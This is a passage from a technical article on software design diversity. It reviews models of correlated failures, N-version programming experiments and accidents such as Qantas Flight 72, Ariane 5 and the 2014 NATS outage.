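where T is the randomly chosen test set and the variance measures how much the result depends on which one the testers happened to use. The extra term arises because a test set that misses a fault in one version may well miss a similar fault in the other.

If a test set has a 50% chance of exposing whatever faults affect the earlier hard inputs with θ = 0.1, testing halves each version's failure rate, from 0.001 to 0.0005. The joint failure rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000025 with separate test sets, but only to 0.00005 with a shared set.

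If tests are hard to devise but easy to run, it makes more sense to run both test sets on both versions than to test each version with its own set. Any input on which both versions still fail would also have made both fail after separate testing, so the pair is at least as reliable, and each version is usually more reliable. If running the tests takes most of the effort, separate sets make more sense.

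Back-to-back testing can make each version more reliable without making the pair more reliable. In the worst case, versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, so testers correct only the faults that affect one version at a time, which the other version would have compensated for in service. In the example, exhaustive testing of this kind would reduce each version's failure rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, but the pair's would stay at 0.0001. The improvement factor would drop from 10 to 1 because either version alone would now be as reliable as the pair.

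Whether better programs gain more or less from diversity therefore depends on how they got better. If testing halves θ on every hard input, the pair's improvement factor doubles to 20. If testing reduces θ to zero on half of the hard inputs and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the factor stays at 10. Littlewood and colleagues compared data from two experiments and found that in one, more reliable versions gained more from voting, while in the other they gained less.

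Other events that affect both teams can make their programs' failures dependent, as a shared test does. If the customer brings the deadline forward, both versions are likely to get worse on the same inputs. If one team finds an ambiguity and the manager sends everyone the same clarification, both versions improve together, or acquire the same mistake if the clarification is wrong. Removing a shared event helps only if nothing else changes. Cancelling the common tests, for example, would remove one source of dependence but would probably leave both programs less reliable. Salako and Strigini conclude that complete isolation may not be the best policy, because communication that makes failures more dependent can also improve each version enough to compensate. They also suggest deliberate links between teams, such as letting both choose their algorithms freely as long as the two differ.

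### Averages and particular pairs

The models give the average failure rate over all the pairs of programs that two teams might have written. A customer buys one pair, and its failure rate can be far from that average.

Suppose again that 1 percent of inputs have θ = 0.1. One program in ten might contain a fault that makes it fail on all of these hard inputs. Both versions would then have the fault in 1 percent of pairs, and those pairs would fail together on every hard input, while the other 99 percent would never fail together. Alternatively, every program might fail on its own random tenth of the hard inputs, and nearly every pair would then have a joint failure rate close to 0.0001. The average joint failure rate and θ(x) for every x are the same in both cases, but a regulator would want to know which case applied. To find out, an engineer would also need the probability that a program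 that fails on one input fails on another, which θ does not give.

Difficulty can rarely be measured directly, because that takes many programs written for the same task. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, found an exception in an archive of mathematical puzzles, which held about 3,000 first attempts at one simple problem. The difficulty of the inputs ranged only from 0.10 to 0.23. By their formula, if the hardest input is k times as difficult as the easiest, the average joint failure rate is at most (k + 1)²/4k times the rate expected if failures were independent. For this problem k is 2.25, so the excess is at most 17 percent. But these programs failed on at least a tenth of inputs, which is far too often for software that controls a reactor.

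The greatest difficulty, θmax, is enough to set a useful limit on how often two versions fail together. Since θ(x)² is never more than θmax × θ(x), the average pair fails together at most θmax times as often as a single version fails. θmax cannot exceed the probability that a program contains any fault at all, so an engineer confident that nine in ten programs from a given process are fault-free could expect a second version to bring at least a tenfold improvement on average. However, Bishop and Strigini say that there is as yet no credible way to estimate difficulty for a specific safety application, and that methods of estimating the chance of a fault-free program are immature.

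Littlewood and colleagues conclude that, for a particular pair of programs, engineers have to measure the reliability of the combined system. They calculate that the system must handle about 46,000 realistic test demands without failing before engineers can be 99 percent confident that it fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. A single program would need the same number of tests.

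## Later experiments: how much reliability extra versions bought

Knight and Leveson's factor of 19 came from one small program, and the difficulty models can't predict the factor for any other. Several groups therefore repeated the measurement with larger programs, stricter procedures or far more versions. They reported improvement factors from 4 to 20,000, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they calculated the factor.

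### Four times better, or thirty

In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored an experiment at four American universities. Twenty two-person teams of graduate students each wrote a Pascal program for an inertial measurement unit, which measures the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft. The unit has eight accelerometers on the four sloping faces of a pyramid, and the program has to identify which have failed and estimate the acceleration from the rest. Every program went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests before running on about 920,000 more. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) compared single versions with groups of versions.

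Ten of the twenty programs had faults. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) traced them to eight mistaken ideas, the most common of which concerned how to identify a bad face. Each program compares the four faces in pairs, making six comparisons, and one bad face causes the three that involve it to fail. Three teams assumed that any three failed comparisons must have a face in common, but only 4 of the 20 possible sets of three do. Five teams mishandled the case of four failed comparisons. One of their programs declared the whole system failed, another found nothing wrong, and a third went wrong in only 3 of the 15 possible combinations.

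Bishop adds that two quite different faults in this part of the program also caused bursts of joint failures, because both took effect just as a sensor's status changed.

Published figures conflict on how much voting reduced failures. According to Bishop, the average three-version system failed only 4 times less often than a single version. Knight and Leveson, using a 1989 draft of the Eckhardt paper, give average failure rates of 0.006 for single versions and 0.0002 for three-version systems, a factor of 30. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since the unrounded rates would still differ by a factor of at least 22.

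The most likely explanation is that the two figures describe different sets of triples. An analyst can average over the 1,140 triples that the twenty programs form, or treat the twenty as a sample from an infinite population of similar programs and average over triples drawn from that population. Walker and Caglayan used both kinds of model. Suppose only one of the twenty programs fails on some input. None of the 1,140 triples can fail there, because the other two members always outvote the faulty one. In the infinite population, however, a twentieth of all programs fail on that input, so a triple fails with probability 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³ = 0.00725, which is only 6.9 times better than a single version's 0.05.

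With this simple form of the endless-supply method, the factor for twenty programs cannot exceed 6.9, and Bishop's figure of 4 is below that limit. The same change of method would lower Knight and Leveson's factor from 19 to about 6.5. Neither Bishop nor Knight and Leveson explain how the NASA figures were calculated, so this explanation of them is an inference. If it is right, the factor of 30 applies to the programs NASA had, and the factor of 4 is a pessimistic forecast for programs not yet written. Independent versions with a failure rate of 0.006 would have given a factor of about 56.

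A buyer can't predict much about any one triple from either average. Bishop reports that 60 to 80 percent of the NASA triples masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about 10 percent cut failures by a fifth or less. In a hypothetical set of ten triples with roughly those proportions, seven never fail, two fail a tenth as often as a single version, and one fails 80 percent as often. The average failure rate is a tenth of a single version's, an improvement factor of 10, but one triple accounts for four-fifths of the failures. Its owner has paid for three programs and cut failures by only a fifth.

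A single bad program can also distort the average, as it did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A wrongly initialised variable in one NASA program caused more than half of the nearly 100,000 failures recorded, according to Cai, Lyu and Vouk in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

### The odds of a fault-free majority

A buyer might prefer to know the chance of getting one of the triples that never fail. Bishop estimates it from p, which here means the probability that a version has no faults at all. All three versions are fault-free with probability p³, and exactly two are with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance of a fault-free majority is therefore

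p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

Bishop applies this to the experiments, including one run by the University of Iowa and Rockwell. In that experiment, teams wrote flight-control software and put it through two rounds of acceptance testing.

| Experiment | Fault-free versions | Chance of a fault-free majority |
|---|---|---|
| Knight–Leveson | 6 of 27 | 12.6% |
| NASA | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Iowa–Rockwell, after one acceptance test | 7 of 12 | 62.4% |
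| Iowa–Rockwell, after both | 11 of 12 | 98.0% |

(Bishop prints 68.4 percent in the third row, but the formula gives 62.4.)

By this measure, Knight and Leveson's triples did worse than single programs, 22 percent of which were fault-free, yet on average the triples failed 19 times less often. The formula is pessimistic because it treats all faulty versions as having the same fault, whereas a voter can often outvote faults that differ. Bishop also tries the opposite assumption, counting a version as harmless unless it belongs to the largest group sharing a fault. This raises the Knight–Leveson figure to 94 percent and the NASA figure to 84 percent. He thinks the NASA figure is probably an upper bound, since different faults can still cause failures on the same input.

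A pair that shuts down safely whenever its versions disagree does better still. It is unsafe only if both are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)². The corresponding risk for a triple is 1 − p²(3 − 2p) = (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which can be up to three times as large. However, the pair needs a safe state to shut down into, which an aircraft in flight seldom has.

Voting reduces risk by the largest factor when the versions are already good. If each version has a 50 percent chance of being fault-free, the risk that three versions lack a fault-free majority is 50 percent, the same as the risk that a single version is faulty. If that chance is 90 percent, the risk is 2.8 percent with three versions and 10 percent with one. At 99 percent, it is 0.03 percent with three and 1 percent with one. Bishop calls it perhaps paradoxical that diversity deserves the most confidence when the software probably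 has no faults. The case for buying extra versions is weaker than these ratios suggest, because at 99 percent two extra versions remove nearly all of a risk that was only 1 percent, and the comparison assumes that the same money could not have improved the single program.

### Whether a stricter process restored independence

John Kelly, one of the UCLA critics, wrote in 1989 that separate development could keep similar errors rare if teams followed "best practice". His evidence included UCLA's six-language landing study, in which illegible text and a team's failure to act on a specification change led to the two shared faults. UCLA then tightened the rules to prevent such procedural lapses.

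The rarity of shared faults in UCLA's programs is weak evidence that diversity made them more reliable. Knight and Leveson found that the failure rates were missing, and without them nobody can calculate an improvement factor. UCLA's six versions also form only 15 pairs in which a fault could be shared, compared with 351 pairs for Knight and Leveson's 27 versions. Identical faults also made up a larger share of the faults found after acceptance than of those found before. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with Knight and Leveson's suspicion that testing removes individual faults more readily than shared ones.

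UCLA's long specification also left little room for different designs, as Knight and Leveson complained. It prescribed exact algorithms for basic operations such as filters and integrators. The researchers had ruled out different algorithms because of timing problems and the difficulty of proving that the results would match. Several of the specification's diagrams also led programmers to write their code in the order of the boxes, from top to bottom. A recovery scheme could restart a failed version using internal values from the others, so all six had to keep the same internal variables, and the researchers eventually forbade any extra ones. Knight and Leveson thought the remaining differences were mostly syntactic, such as whether a procedure received its data as parameters or read global variables. With so much already decided, the programmers had fewer chances to make mistakes, shared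 or not. The low count of shared faults is therefore poor evidence that isolating the teams made their errors independent.

Iowa and Rockwell used a refined version of UCLA's process, and the programs were clearly better. Each team raised about 11 questions on the specification, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment, and no specification faults turned up after acceptance testing. The programs had about 0.5 faults per thousand lines after the first acceptance test and 0.05 after the second. Bishop puts the figure at about 3 for Knight and Leveson's programs and 1 for NASA's.

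After the first test, the average Iowa–Rockwell triple was about 13 times more reliable than a single version, or about 58 times counting the voting system's ability to correct errors. After the second test, only one of the twelve programs was still faulty, so no triple could fail. The factor of 13 is lower than Knight and Leveson's 19, although the Iowa–Rockwell programs had far fewer faults. The process produced better programs, but these results do not show that their remaining failures were independent.

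The strongest evidence for a strict process comes from Hong Kong, where Cai and colleagues repeated the NASA task in 2002. Thirty-four teams of four undergraduates wrote the program in C from a corrected specification. In 100,000 random tests, thirty programs never failed, and the other four failed 4,731 times in total. There were only 57 tests on which two programs failed together, and three programs never failed on the same test.

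Cai and colleagues first calculate that a triple is about 15,000 times as reliable as a single version, then use a statistical model to give a range of 900 to 20,000. Both results depend on a mistake. Cai and colleagues divide the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible triples, but each joint failure of two versions defeats all 32 triples that contain both. The average triple therefore fails 57 × 32 / 5,984 = 0.305 times, against 139 for the average single version, which makes it about 456 times as reliable. This is still the largest improvement for triples in any of these experiments.

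The total number of joint failures even looks like independence, which would have produced about 63. The individual pairs do not:

| Pair of versions | Joint failures expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as chance predicts. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, because version 22 failed mostly when a sensor broke down during the test, and version 29 failed only in a class of exceptional cases. The first pair's excess and the second pair's shortfall happened to cancel out. Only four programs were faulty, so one more careless team could have changed the result considerably. Version 34, which took part in all 57 joint failures, was a poor program with some answers hard-coded to suit a particular test. Cai and colleagues credit the improvement over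 the NASA experiment to a cleaner process, a corrected specification and better training of programmers, but the comparison cannot separate these causes.

### Contest entries by the thousand

Experiments with 12 or 34 versions cannot show how the benefit changes with the quality of the programs, because hardly any faulty programs are left once quality is high. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) instead used 36,123 usable entries for a single problem from a public programming contest run from the University of Valladolid. Each program is given two whole numbers. For every starting number between them, it repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. It then reports the length of the longest chain. About a third of the first attempts they classified did not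 allow for the larger number coming first.

The researchers kept only each author's first attempt, then removed the least reliable programs step by step and recalculated how often two randomly chosen programs would fail together. A pair fails only when both programs fail, so if failures were independent, pairing would reduce the failure probability by a factor of one divided by the failure probability of a single program. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) extends the analysis to 89,402 programs written for sixty problems.

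| Average failure probability of the programs | Measured factor for a pair | Factor under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 19 | 10 to 100 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 68 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 135 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

(A misprint repeats the middle range for the factor of 19, which must belong to the least reliable programs.)

Poor programs failed almost independently. As the programs improved, the factor rose but levelled off at around 100, so when one program failed, the other also failed about one time in a hundred. The difficulty function explains this. In a pool of poor programs, many different faults spread the failures over much of the input range. Removing the worst programs leaves a few faults that several authors made and that affect the same few inputs.

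The factor also varied widely between problems whose programs had similar average quality. In one problem, which was to find the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the most reliable of the faulty programs all failed on the same input, 9,375, so adding a second version at that level of quality gave no improvement.

Pairing programs written in different languages helped only slightly. A pair of one C and one Pascal program was about 13 percent more reliable than a random pair, even though Pascal programmers made far fewer mistakes in loops than C programmers did. C and Pascal are similar, so languages that differ more might help more, but the result gives little reason to think that UCLA's use of six languages added much protection.

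Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, object that the contest programs are too simple, and the versions far too numerous, to represent real practice. Most programs were a few dozen to a few hundred lines long, and most of the programmers were probably students, so van der Meulen makes no claims about larger programs. Even so, the improvement factors are of the same order as those from the controlled experiments. A two-out-of-three vote fails up to three times as often as a pair that needs only one correct version, so a factor of 135 for pairs corresponds to at least 45 for voted triples. The factor for triples was 19 for Knight and Leveson's programs and probably about 30 for NASA's.

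## Shared specifications and other hidden common causes

In most of the experiments described so far, every team worked from the same specification. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused any of the shared faults. But in two experiments with reactor protection programs, the specification was the main source of the remaining faults.

### Faults that survive testing

In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), three teams separately wrote programs to shut down a reactor when its power rose too high. *PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) describes how the researchers then ran the programs against each other to find any remaining faults. According to Bishop, the tests exposed no mistakes in design or coding, which he links to experienced programmers and good quality control. The tests did expose seven faults, all caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements.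 Five were in only one version, and two were in two versions. Bishop and Pullen later used the same programs to study error masking.

An unclear requirement need not produce a shared fault, because programmers may interpret it differently. In five of the seven cases, only one team misinterpreted the requirement, so a majority vote would have rejected its version's output. In the other two, most of the teams shared the wrong interpretation. If a requirement had been clear but wrong, all three teams would probably have implemented it as written, and their programs would have agreed. Comparing the programs' outputs could therefore reveal unclear requirements, but not clear requirements that were wrong.

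In the other experiment, at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, three programs in three languages were based on one specification. Bishop gives the number of faults found in total and the number left after acceptance testing:

| Origin of fault | Found in total | Left after acceptance testing | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 12 | 10 | 17% |
| Design and coding | 92 | 8 | 91% |
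| All | 104 | 18 | 83% |

The last column assumes that the 18 remaining faults are among the 104. Specification faults rose from about an eighth of the total to more than half. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault.

Testers usually work out the right answers from the specification, so their tests tend to miss errors in it. Suppose a relief valve needs to open at 90 bar, but the specification gives the limit as 100. If a programmer types 110 by mistake, the program will fail a test at 105 bar. But a program with the limit set to 100 will pass every test, because the tester also expects the valve to stay shut at 95. More testing of this kind removes more of the programmers' own mistakes, so a growing share of the remaining faults are ones that every version inherited from the specification.

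### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

The computers were responding to false readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own air data unit, and three primary flight control computers that read all three units. Each computer has a command channel, which calculates how to move the control surfaces, and a monitor channel, which repeats the calculation and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but the ATSB states that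 the teams used the same specification.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three readings, which discards any single wild value. Angle of attack was an exception. Sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage, so when the aircraft slips sideways they can both be wrong and outvote sensor 1 on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

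1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle reading, the computer stopped using both and relied on the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a reading remained out of line for more than one second, the computer rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computer accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2. For this one sample, it did not check for a sudden deviation or apply the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

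On Flight 72, air data unit 1 began to send brief false values, probably because its processor was labelling one quantity's values as another's. One false value, or spike, triggered the 1.2-second hold but ended within a second, so the computer did not reject the unit. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present when the hold ended. The computer averaged it with sensor 2's reading of 2.3 degrees and used the result, about 26 degrees. Two protective functions then moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in a simulation with these values. If the computer had used the middle of the three readings instead, the value would have been close to 2.3 degrees, because the other two air data units were working normally.

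The monitor channel made the same error as the command channel because both followed the same rule. It detected a discrepancy only because their clocks were not synchronised, so the channels sampled the sensors at slightly different moments and their false values began and ended at different times. This mismatch did not register as a fault until about two seconds after the dive began. Other primary computers took over, but they used the same algorithm, and less than three minutes later another set of spikes caused a second, smaller dive. The A330 also has two secondary computers with different hardware and software, but in normal operation they carry out orders that a primary computer has calculated.

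The flaw came from an attempt to fix a different problem. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct reading from sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second hold. It considered this the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so it required a fresh reading when the hold ended. The safety assessment listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but only as a result of two air data units being wrong at once. Airbus assumed that the algorithm could tolerate any failure of a single unit. The unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes in its own failure analysis.

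ATSB considered calling this an incomplete requirement but thought that might not be very useful. A requirement to tolerate any failure of one unit would not necessarily have revealed the flaw, because Airbus believed the algorithm already met that requirement. A requirement to tolerate repeated spikes would have helped more, but the engineers would realistically have written one only if they already knew of the danger. ATSB thought the engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining how the algorithm handled every type of input in each mode, and especially when it switched between modes.

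The accident was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours. ATSB judged this rate acceptable under the certification guidance for a "hazardous" failure, the category below "catastrophic". According to ATSB (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one unit cannot affect it. Using separate teams may well have protected the A330 against coding mistakes, but not against a flawed rule that both teams had been told to follow.

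### Other things that versions share

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) summarises a general warning in the aviation software standard DO-178C that any step completed before the versions separate remains a potential source of common errors. Versions can also acquire common faults later, while the teams are still working or after they have finished.

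Clarifications to a shared specification can be a common cause of faults. When a team finds a problem in the specification, the coordinator usually sends the correction to every team. The teams in the NASA experiment asked about 3,000 questions in total, and a wrong answer sent to all of them could have put the same fault in every program. Failing to follow a correction is also dangerous, as it was in UCLA's landing study.

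Programmers who have never met may have learned from the same textbooks, much as separately developed AI models may have learned from the same web pages. A shared gap in their training can lead to the same fault, as with the cosine mistake in Knight and Leveson's programs. Ashmore and colleagues write that it is unclear how much a shared software education reduces diversity. They suggest that international projects might help, because programmers from different countries may have learned different approaches.

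Separate programs often depend on the same compiler, operating system or library. Littlewood and Strigini warn that developers usually have no defence against design faults in the products their software runs on. Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same comparison function, in effect a small shared library, and its limited precision turned the cosine mistake into wrong answers. Ashmore and colleagues mention a case in which researchers deliberately introduced common failures through the start-up code of programs whose other parts were quite diverse.

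Shared tests can leave the same fault in every version. Researchers later repeated PODS and found 31 of 33 distinct faults by running the programs against each other. They then compared the resulting programs with the original PODS versions, which they had regarded as perfect. Bishop reports that the originals shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

How testers handle disagreements between programs matters too. In the repeat of PODS, researchers examined all three programs after any disagreement. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as detected only if a majority vote identified it, so when two versions shared a fault and outvoted the correct one, the fault went unnoticed. They found only 18 of 27 faults in one experiment and 123 of 270 in the other, and Bishop thinks the voting rule may partly explain why.

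Sensors can undermine diversity even when the software is correct. On the 1991 test flight, two sensors on the same side of the aircraft were wrong at the same time. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched up without any command from the pilots. Unlike the A330, it had a single air data unit with redundant parts inside. The ATSB found that two accelerometers in the unit had failed and that a design problem in its software had made it treat readings from one of them as valid. Separately written flight control programs would all have received the same wrong data.

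Maintenance can make versions more alike. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that running an older version of a program beside the latest one is a cheap way to get some diversity, but inappropriate if the new version fixed a safety problem. The operator then has to correct the old version too, and each such correction removes a difference between them. Changing a shared specification has a wider effect. On the A330, a redesign in 1991 put the same flaw into both channels of all three primary computers. Leaving a specification alone can be equally dangerous when the system around it changes, as when the Ariane 5 rocket kept a requirement from Ariane 4.

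### What separate specifications, formal notation and different measurements leave in place

An obvious remedy is to give each team its own specification. Yoo and Seong (1998), in *Experimental Analysis of Specification Language Impact on NPP Software Diversity*, tried this with a nuclear protection system and concluded that using different specification languages was effective against common software failures. Bishop, however, considers the effect on common design faults uncertain and warns that the two specifications may not be equivalent. If one requires a valve to open at 100 bar or above and the other requires it to open above 100 bar, the versions will behave differently at exactly 100 bar even if both teams program perfectly. He expects developers to use a single good specification unless they can prove mathematically that two are equivalent.

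Even two equivalent specifications usually come from the same earlier decisions. PODS had two specifications for its three programs, but all three programs had to meet the same requirement, and omissions and ambiguities in that requirement caused every fault that the tests found. If the right limit for a valve is 90 bar, two careful specifications that both set it at 100 bar will produce two versions that fail together.

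Littlewood and Strigini suggest another use for a second specification. The programmers of version A could work from the first document and its testers from the second, with the documents swapped for version B. A tester would then be less likely to share the programmer's misreading, and nobody would have to work from two documents at once. This would make both the individual versions and the pair more reliable, but they do not report a trial.

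Formal notation reduces ambiguity because every symbol has an exact meaning. Bishop reports that in experiments, relatively formal notations reduced the number of faults caused by unclear or incomplete specifications. Airbus had specified the A330's flight controls in a formal graphical language, and had used it to generate code for simulations before building the computers. This reduced the risk that programmers would misunderstand the 1.2-second rule, but the rule itself was wrong. A precise specification does make it easier to do the kind of systematic examination that the ATSB thought would have found the flaw.

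Developers can also plant errors in a specification. Voas and Kassab developed a tool, described in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, that simulates such errors and monitors their effect on a system with several versions. It can help show where a system is vulnerable, but developers still have to think of the right kind of error to simulate.

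*Functional diversity* goes further by using different measurements or physical means to protect against the same hazard, as many reactors do. The versions then have different requirements, so a mistake in one set need not appear in the other. US nuclear guidance quoted by the National Academies requires a diverse backup wherever a common failure could disable a safety function, and allows the backup to perform a different function. The ATSB mentions a modest version for the A330, which would have checked whether the angle of attack was plausible given the aircraft's pitch.

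Functional diversity costs more because developers have to duplicate more of the work, beginning with the requirements. Littlewood and Strigini report a general opinion that it is the most effective kind of diversity, and they broadly agree. Differences in requirements carry over into design and coding, but differences in coding alone, such as writing one version in C and the other in Pascal, cannot correct a faulty requirement that both teams received.

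Design diversity does not guarantee independent failures. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999), in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, say that developers often assume it does, and that later work has refuted this assumption. They also note that there is very little evidence about how well any particular measure for increasing diversity works, since each experiment covered only one program. Combining two measures may add little if the first has already made the teams' problems as different as they can be.

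The table shows which common causes each remedy is likely to leave in place. It is based on how the remedies work, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Common cause | Separate specifications | Formal notation | Functional diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Wrong or missing requirement | Remains if both specifications have the same source | Remains | Reduced, unless nobody foresaw the hazard |
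| Shared training | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Partly reduced, because the teams solve different problems |
| Shared compiler or library | Mostly remains | Remains | Partly reduced, because the programs differ more |
| Shared sensor | Remains | Remains | Removed if the measurements use separate sensors |
| Same faulty change made to every version | Remains if the change comes from a common source | Remains | Reduced if the versions have separate requirements |

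Bishop recommends diversity at the level of the whole system when the requirements themselves may be wrong. When the requirements are well established and functional diversity is not a real option, as in railway interlocking, he considers separately written programs a viable choice.

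## Ariane 5 and other failures of identical backups

The best-known case of an identical backup failing along with the main unit is the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. Investigators recovered both failed units from the debris and read their memories, and later simulations reproduced the failure. The official inquiry board therefore considered the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt (Lions 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

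### A countdown feature that kept running in flight

Ariane 5 had two inertial units with identical hardware and software. They used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's orientation and movement. One unit was active and the other was on standby. The main computer steered the engine nozzles using the active unit's data, and would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. The units' software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

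The fault was in the alignment function, which prepared a unit for launch by finding the direction of gravity and north. On Ariane 4, this function ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, continuing after lift-off. Keeping it running let the launch team restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without a normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes and might have made them miss the launch window. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it. The board presumed that they had not wanted to change software that worked well.

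The alignment function calculated the *horizontal bias*, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, as a 64-bit floating-point number. The program then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. A larger value would cause an *exception*, an error that interrupts the program, unless the programmers had added code to handle it.

The developers had analysed the code and found seven variables whose conversion could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The horizontal bias stayed within the limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out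 of the inertial unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables.

The rocket was lost in just over two seconds. Times are measured from the main engine's ignition command, about seven seconds before lift-off:

1. At 36.7 seconds, the horizontal bias in the standby unit exceeded the limit. The conversion caused an exception and the unit shut down.
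2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. To correct a deviation that had not occurred, it swung the nozzles of the two boosters, and then that of the main engine, to their extreme positions.
4. At about 39 seconds, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. Aerodynamic forces separated the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

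The alignment function would have stopped by itself about eight seconds later.

The hardware in both units was working. They shut down because their specification required the processor to stop after any exception, and they could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation was too difficult. Lions traces this rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. Turning off a broken unit and using the spare makes sense for such failures, but here the spare had the same fault.

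### Whether a second program would have saved Ariane 5

The rocket would probably have survived if one of its inertial units had run a separately written program that could handle the large value. If that unit had been active, it would have kept working, and if it had been on standby, the main computer could have switched to it.

A second team could have avoided the exception by using a larger integer, capping the value at 32,767, or writing a more efficient program that left enough processor time to protect all seven variables. The horizontal bias served no purpose after lift-off, so a wrong value would probably have done no harm as long as the unit kept running.

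However, partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided to leave the conversion unprotected. They might well have given a second team the same assurance that the value would stay small. The second team would also have received the same specification, which omitted Ariane 5's trajectory and required the alignment function to run after lift-off and the unit to shut down after any exception. A second unit running a different program might have handled the horizontal bias correctly, but any other unhandled exception would still have shut it down.

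In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the probability that a second program would also have failed on this input is the input's difficulty. We can't estimate it from a single lost rocket. The missing trajectory made a second failure more likely, but far from certain, because a second team could reasonably have stored the number in other ways.

The board did not specifically call for separately written software in any of its 14 recommendations. Its first was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, which would have prevented the loss. It also recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data.

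Better testing could also have revealed the fault. The supplier could have put an inertial unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for Ariane 5's flight, which would have exposed the failure, according to Lions. The project also simulated many complete flights, but it had decided in 1992 to use specially written software models in place of the real inertial units. Running a real unit and its model on the same simulated flight would have been a form of back-to-back testing. The real unit would have shut down at 36.7 seconds, while the model would presumably have kept running.

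### December 2014: a limit of 151 instead of 193

On the afternoon of 12 December 2014, a computer failure disrupted air traffic control over England and Wales. NATS, the company that runs the service, had a primary and a secondary server, both with the same software, to send flight data to the controllers' workstations. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how both servers shut down.

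The software kept a table of the roles that controllers and supervisors were performing. It could support 193 roles, civil and military together, but one check used the civil limit of 151. The mistake dated from the 1990s, and the software containing it had been in operational use since 2002. On 11 December, NATS added some military roles, and the total reached 153 for the first time. The next day, a controller accidentally put a workstation into "Watching Mode", which made the server build a table of all 153 roles. The table failed the check, which caused an exception.

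The primary server shut down by design, because a mismatch between the server and the workstations could have shown controllers the wrong data. When the secondary server took over, the workstation automatically resent the same command to it. Resending the command would have been the right response to a hardware failure, but here it shut down the secondary server as well.

As on Ariane 5, the function that triggered the failure was unnecessary. NATS had decided in 1998 that controllers did not need Watching Mode, but had left it in the software and told them not to use it. They still selected it by mistake several times a week, because its button was next to the one they meant to press. Tests had not revealed the fault, partly because the test team preferred a realistic set-up with 146 roles, five below the mistaken limit.

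One server was working again after about an hour, but the last flight restrictions remained until 20:30. NATS attributed 14,863 minutes of delay across 353 flights to the failure, and estimated that airlines cancelled about 150 other flights. Including knock-on effects, the failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. Walmsley and colleagues found no breach of the safety rules on separation between aircraft.

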